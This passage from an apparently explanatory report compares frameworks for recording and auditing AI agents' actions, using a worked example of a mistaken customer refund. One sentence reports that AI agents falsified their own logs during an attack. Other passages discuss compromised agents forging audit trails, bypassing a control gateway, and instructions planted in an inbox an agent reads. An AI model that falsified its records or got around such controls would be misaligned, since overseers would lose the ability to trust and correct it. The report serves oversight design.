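| 8. Did the action comply? | Covered | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| 9. Who was asked, what did they see, and what did they decide? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 10. Who could stop or reverse it? | Absent | Partly | Absent | Covered |
| 11. Is the record complete and unaltered? | Covered | Partly | Covered | Partly |
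| 12. Can an outsider check it? | Partly | Partly | Covered | Partly |
| Tested as a working system? | Parts only | No; a review | No; a proposal | No; advice |

The agencies' guide does well on coverage partly because general advice can mention a subject without specifying how to record it. For example, it recommends making an agent's reasoning observable but gives no format. Nian and colleagues cover fewer questions but define what a complete answer would contain, which makes their framework easier to test and criticise. Kühlewind and Birkholz go furthest on outside checking, because their design lets another party hold proof of what a company recorded. However, it has not yet been implemented. In May, the request for the IETF session listed OpenTelemetry as a possible basis for an implementation, marked "TBD".

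The research frameworks are weakest on stopping or reversing an action, which only Surapani and colleagues include in their aims. This is understandable because an audit happens after the action, but a regulator asking why agent B kept paying after Maria pressed the stop button would need records of stops and reversals just as much as any others.

Outside checking is also less settled than the marks suggest. Nian and colleagues say it is an open problem how several organisations could reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the evidence and none is allowed to see all of it. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved a version of this problem in July by contacting each other and publishing separate reports. Two companies in a lawsuit over a refund would be less willing to cooperate in this way.

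None of the four frameworks fully covers question 7 or question 9. They all provide for checking an action against rules or permissions, but none of their basic models includes keeping the old text of P7. They all also allow for human approval but include little about what the approver saw. A company could build its records exactly as Nian and colleagues or Kühlewind and Birkholz describe and still have no record that Maria's screen left out the account number.

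## Where the frameworks disagree

The published frameworks often give Maria's employer different advice on the same question. They differ on where one layer ends and the next begins, who should write the record, whether a company's own log is enough, whether blocking bad actions matters more than reconstructing them afterward, and how many agents need full records.

The disagreement about boundaries is mostly about terminology, at least inside one company. Who should write the record and whether an internal log is enough depend mainly on whom the record's reader trusts. The other two disagreements are largely about facts a company could measure.

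### Where delegation belongs

The twelve questions list the delegation chain under identity, which fits how token exchange works. One signed token names Maria, agent A and agent B, so the system that issues identities also has the information about who acts for whom.

Surapani and colleagues treat delegation as a separate layer. They argue that a valid identity establishes only who is calling, so an agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a particular request. If Maria's grant expired at noon, the payment service could correctly identify agent B at 14:02, but agent B would no longer have the authority to request the payment.

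*The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026) uses yet another division, keeping identity separate and grouping delegation with policy. It is an individual proposal to the IETF for evidence about agents' consequential actions and has no official standing.

Inside one company, an auditor doesn't need to know which layer the records belong to, as long as they state who gave which authority to whom. The choice of layer matters more when different organisations run the layers.

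Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating credentials, raised such a case with the IETF proponents in May. A consumer lets an agent shop on many retail sites, some of which recognise customers only by a session cookie, a code that the browser sends with each request. The delegation is not visible to those sites.

Suppose the agent buys a 900-euro camera that the customer never asked for. If delegation is part of identity, the shop should record it when it checks who is buying. But the shop has only the cookie, so it will record the customer as the buyer, and nobody has to keep a record of the delegation. If delegation is a separate layer, anyone who passes on or receives authority must record the delegation, however the shop handles logins. The agent's supplier would then have to keep the customer's instruction, the spending limit and the expiry time, which the customer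 would need to show that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Sweeney asked for guidance on chains that include such sites. Kuehlewind (2026) replied that the composition of delegation chains was out of scope, although the audit design should also work with methods other than OAuth. That limit may be sensible for a new working group, but it leaves the customer's problem for someone else to solve.

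A privacy measure in Kühlewind and Birkholz also affects what each party must keep. When a request leaves a company, the company could replace the names in the delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the key that links the code to the names. An outside payment service's record of the refund would then name nobody. If Maria's employer deleted the key after six months, nobody could tell from the service's record who had acted, even if the service kept it for ten years.

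### Whether an approval is a decision or an event

A policy engine checks for Maria's approval as one of the facts it needs, finds it and returns "allow". The approval is still separate from the policy decision, and the engine's log does not cover both.

Schrock's proposal forbids presenting a machine's "allow" as a person's approval unless separate, verified evidence shows that a person gave it. Kühlewind and Birkholz record an approval as one event and any resulting change in permissions as another. In their example, a user's approval extends an agent's rights from reading a calendar to writing in it, and the record of that change lists the approval as its trigger.

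The difference matters if Maria approves refunds in another supplier's chat program, which sends the gateway only the word "approved". If the approval counts as a policy decision, the company only has to keep the gateway's entry, and the chat supplier can delete its messages after 30 days. When the customer complains on day 60, the company can show that the gateway received an approval, but not what Maria saw. If the approval counts as an event that needs its own record, the company must copy the message Maria saw and her answer, or have the supplier keep them for as long as the company keeps the payment record.

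Keeping both records seems right, because the gateway needs only the answer but an auditor also needs the question. This doesn't require agreement on the number of layers. A shared format could settle the practical part of the dispute by specifying who must keep each record, and contracts could do the same in the meantime.

### Who should write the record

The software that runs an agent is usually best placed to record the task, because it handles the complaint, agent A's message and every attempted payment, including those that never reach the payment service. Recording at a lower level can lose the meaning of what happened. Zhang points out that operating-system tools log individual system operations but can't connect them to what the agent was trying to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a system is simpler to deploy when the same program runs the agent and records its actions.

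They still call for an independent auditing service, because an agent's record of its own actions can't provide a third party with evidence that nobody can later deny. The payment service's record also helps, because agent B can't write to it.

Sato (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, argues for a recorder that is independent of both the agent and the company running it. A separate program, the governance kernel, would generate and sign a record of changes in authorisation, human oversight decisions, the enforcement of prohibitions, and what the agent committed to do before it acted. The kernel would have to run in an attested environment, with its signing key tied to that environment. The design is meant to stop a compromised agent from forging or dropping its audit trail. Sato wrote this in an email promoting his own draft standard, and the email reports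 no tests.

Each recorder would miss something different. The table assumes that the independent recorder is at the gateway:

| Event | Agent's own software | Payment service | Independent recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A tells agent B which account to use | Records it | Never sees it | Records it only if the message passes through the gateway |
| The gateway refuses a refund of 1,200 euros | Records it | Never sees it | Records it |
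| The payment service sends 1,200 euros | Records the reply it received | Records the payment | Records the request and reply |
| Someone uses a leaked key to call the payment service directly | Probably misses it | Records it, under the key's name | Misses it |

The last row describes a limit on what Sato's kernel could achieve. Schrock warns that a control covers only the paths that go through it, and that an administrator, another interface or a direct credential can bypass it. Attestation could prove that the kernel was genuine, but not that every refund went through it.

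The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against relying on any one source of logs. OpenAI's agents sometimes falsified their own logs, while Hugging Face's platform logs contained little about how the agents had organised the attack.

A test could settle which events each recorder can capture. A company could run the same 40 complaints in a test system with all three recorders and plant faults, such as an agent that misreports a payment, a service that drops entries, and an administrator who bypasses the gateway. Counting the events each recorder missed would show which combination works best.

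The customer couldn't use the test to decide which record to believe when two conflict. If Maria's employer runs all three recorders, it makes little difference to the customer which one wrote the entry. She would probably do better with a record from a bank or an outside payment service, since neither has much reason to protect her supplier's agents. But a payment service that made the mistake itself would have a reason to hide it.

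### Whether the company's own log is enough

Schrock, whose company is named after the protocol, concedes that the usual logins, permissions and logs are enough under two conditions. The agents must work inside a single trusted organisation, and there must be no need to export or preserve evidence that others can verify independently.

Schrock narrows the exemption by listing situations in which stronger evidence is useful, any one of which is enough to rule out the exemption. These include actions that move money, change infrastructure, disclose protected data, create a legal commitment or have a physical effect, and cases in which someone must check an authorisation after the original operator has become unavailable. An agent that tidies a company's test files would qualify for ordinary logging, but Maria's refund would not, because it moves money and its consequences fall on someone outside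 the company.

Quadri starts from the opposite default and argues that governance needs evidence that is tied to a particular agent and that third parties can check. By mid-2026, several agent-monitoring platforms had added audit logs, but Quadri calls these "operator-internal" because they record things like who changed what and who ran an evaluation. The paper's main example is a bank with four agents that handle loan applications, including one that checks documents and another that screens applicants against sanctions lists. A rejected applicant has good reason to want evidence of what those agents did beyond the bank's own account.

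Sato (2026) makes the same demand in the abstract of *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, asking whether "any of this" can be proven to a regulator. Proving an answer to a regulator is harder than finding it internally.

KYA, Quadri's own system, doesn't yet meet this requirement, because only the company running the first version can verify its records. The paper's list of threats includes a compromised operator who alters old records, but the paper also assumes that the operator who holds the chain's secret key is trustworthy. Both can be true only if the person who alters the records has no access to the key. So far, the paper gives stronger evidence of demand for outside verification than of how easily people can get it.

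Part of this dispute is about what a signature proves. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their integrity scale because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. Schrock counters that a valid signature can authenticate an untrustworthy statement, and therefore wants the party relying on the evidence, not the party presenting it, to choose which keys to trust. Both points hold, because a signature can reveal later changes by anyone without the key but can't show that the record was true in the first place.

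A company could reasonably keep only an internal log. Most complaints probably end without anyone suggesting that the company forged its records, and accountants already compare internal records with bank statements. Outside verification also involves more parties and can reveal when the company's agents were active.

The company has to choose how strongly to protect its records before it knows whether there will be a dispute, because, as Nian and colleagues point out, an investigator can't add stronger protection to old records afterwards. Schrock's condition that nobody needs to export the evidence is therefore a prediction, and a risky one for payments to customers. Sending a hash of the log to an outside witness every few minutes would be an easy precaution.

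No experiment can settle whom a customer should trust, but the company could ask its bank, insurer and regulator what evidence they would accept, and count how often anyone has questioned the authenticity of its logs. A law could also settle the matter for certain actions by requiring evidence that outsiders can check. The proposed IETF group would not settle it, because the draft charter that Kuehlewind circulated excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks.

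### Whether blocking matters more than reconstructing

Stopping the refund to the wrong account would have helped the customer much more than an excellent explanation of it. Surapani and colleagues make enforcement central for this kind of reason. They want a decision on whether to allow each tool call, because an agent given broad permission at the start of a task may later use it for something nobody intended. If a company can fund only one project this year, a working check on payments looks like the obvious choice.

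Zhang thinks the field already focuses too much on setting limits for agents. Researchers and companies have built many ways to do this, but Zhang finds that these systems leave no lasting record that an outsider could verify. A rule also stops only what its author foresaw. P7 would catch an unapproved refund of 1,200 euros but allow a refund of 300 euros sent to the wrong person.

Nian and colleagues reply that there is no need to choose, because enforcement also produces evidence. An enforcement point has access to the proposed action, the rule and the decision together, and it can sign a record of all three before the action takes place. In their analysis, this is the only stage at which a system can both observe an action and create protected evidence of it. Their group's enforcement point, Aegis, already works this way.

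The paper's own review shows that enforcement doesn't automatically produce this evidence. It describes two other enforcement systems, AgentSpec and AGrail, that check agents' actions but keep the history only in working memory, so neither saves a lasting audit record. A company using such a system might block a bad refund on Monday and be unable to explain why on Friday. Enforcement therefore makes good evidence easy to collect, provided that someone designs the system to save it.

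The dependence also runs the other way, because some blocks are impossible without a record. Suppose Maria approves one refund of 1,200 euros, and two copies of the gateway receive the request. Under Schrock's proposal, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Before contacting the payment service, the gateway records in a shared store that it has used Maria's approval. If it can't save this entry, it refuses the payment.
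2. The second copy finds that the approval has already been used and refuses the request.
3. The first copy records that it is about to send the payment, then sends it.
4. The connection breaks before a reply arrives. The gateway marks the refund as "indeterminate", because the money may or may not have left, and doesn't send it again.
5. The gateway obtains reliable evidence from the payment service and records whether the payment went through.

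Without the entry in step 1, both copies could pay. Without the status in step 4, the gateway might treat the missing reply as a failure and pay again. The same records can also be used to explain the first payment.

Better models would not remove the need for records either. Nian and colleagues argue that many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals that change after a company deploys its agents. Agent B could follow every instruction and still pay the wrong person because someone had mistyped the account number in the customer database, and only a record of the lookup would show that the agent was not at fault.

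Past errors can help the company decide whether to spend money first on enforcement or on records. Suppose it finds 20 wrong refunds from last year, and a rule it could realistically have written would have stopped 14 of them. Better enforcement is then probably more urgent. If a rule would have stopped only four, the company needs records to learn more about how the errors arise. It should also weigh the errors by cost, since one wrong payment of 50,000 euros may matter more than the other 19 together.

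### Whether every agent needs the full set of answers

Zhang wants the right to a record of every action built into the structure of an agent system, not offered as an optional feature. Zhang says people don't need to control each decision, which would be inefficient, as long as they can find out later what the agent did.

Schrock replies, in effect, that most of what agents do isn't worth this effort, since an agent's involvement alone doesn't make a low-risk interaction consequential. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise call for attestation and outside registration only for consequential records. Nian and colleagues allow the required record quality to vary with the risk.

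The overheads people usually mention first are small. Aegis's typical delay per call would add less than two seconds in total to the 200 tool calls in Maria's batch. Quadri reports that KYA can handle about 1,800 operations a second with 20 processes running at once. Storage is also cheap, according to figures from Rhodes and Kang. Checking a very large log needn't take much data either. Zhang cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only three kilobytes.

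Staff time is much more expensive. If someone spent 20 seconds approving each of the 200 tool calls, the batch would take more than an hour. Approving only the 40 refunds would take about 13 minutes, and if three of them exceeded 500 euros, approving only those three would take three minutes at a minute each. Requesting approval for every call would also make the approvals worse, because people pay less attention as requests accumulate. The case for concentrating human approval on high-stakes actions is therefore very strong.

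The main difficulty with records is that the stakes may be unknown when the action takes place. Most companies would probably classify reading a complaint as low-risk, but in the refund case, that may have been when a false account number entered the task. Surapani and colleagues include low-risk reads in their definition of a tool call for a similar reason. An agent needs permission to read an inbox, but an attacker can also leave instructions there.

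Classifying tools in advance is also a lot of work. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions instead of just retrieving information. Each company uses only a tiny fraction of these, but it would have to review its own list whenever a supplier added a function.

Storage is cheap, so the best objection to recording everything is still privacy. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively and removing or encrypting sensitive details, but acknowledge they haven't shown which methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

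A company could test how well it predicts the stakes by classifying each kind of action as low or high risk, keeping full records of both for a year, and then checking which records explained the serious errors. If the records of low-risk actions almost never did, the company could safely record less about those actions. If they often did, selective recording would leave many errors unexplained. How much personal data it is fair to keep in order to explain one more error would still be a value judgment.

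Assigning risk levels to actions rather than agents would help. Agent B both looks up addresses and sends money, so a single risk level would be too strict for the lookups or too lax for the payments. The company could record basic facts about every action, such as the agent, principal, tool, time and outcome, and reserve human approval and outside verification for actions that move money, disclose private data or are hard to reverse.

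The company could put the inputs in a temporary store and delete them after 30 days if the task ends without a consequential action. If the task leads to a refund, the company would keep all of its inputs for as long as the customer can dispute the payment. Nobody would have to predict which complaint will matter. However, the inputs would already be gone if a seemingly harmless task caused harm that took more than 30 days to appear, such as when an agent only changed a customer's account number for later use. Changes to payment details should therefore count as consequential even though no money moves at the time.
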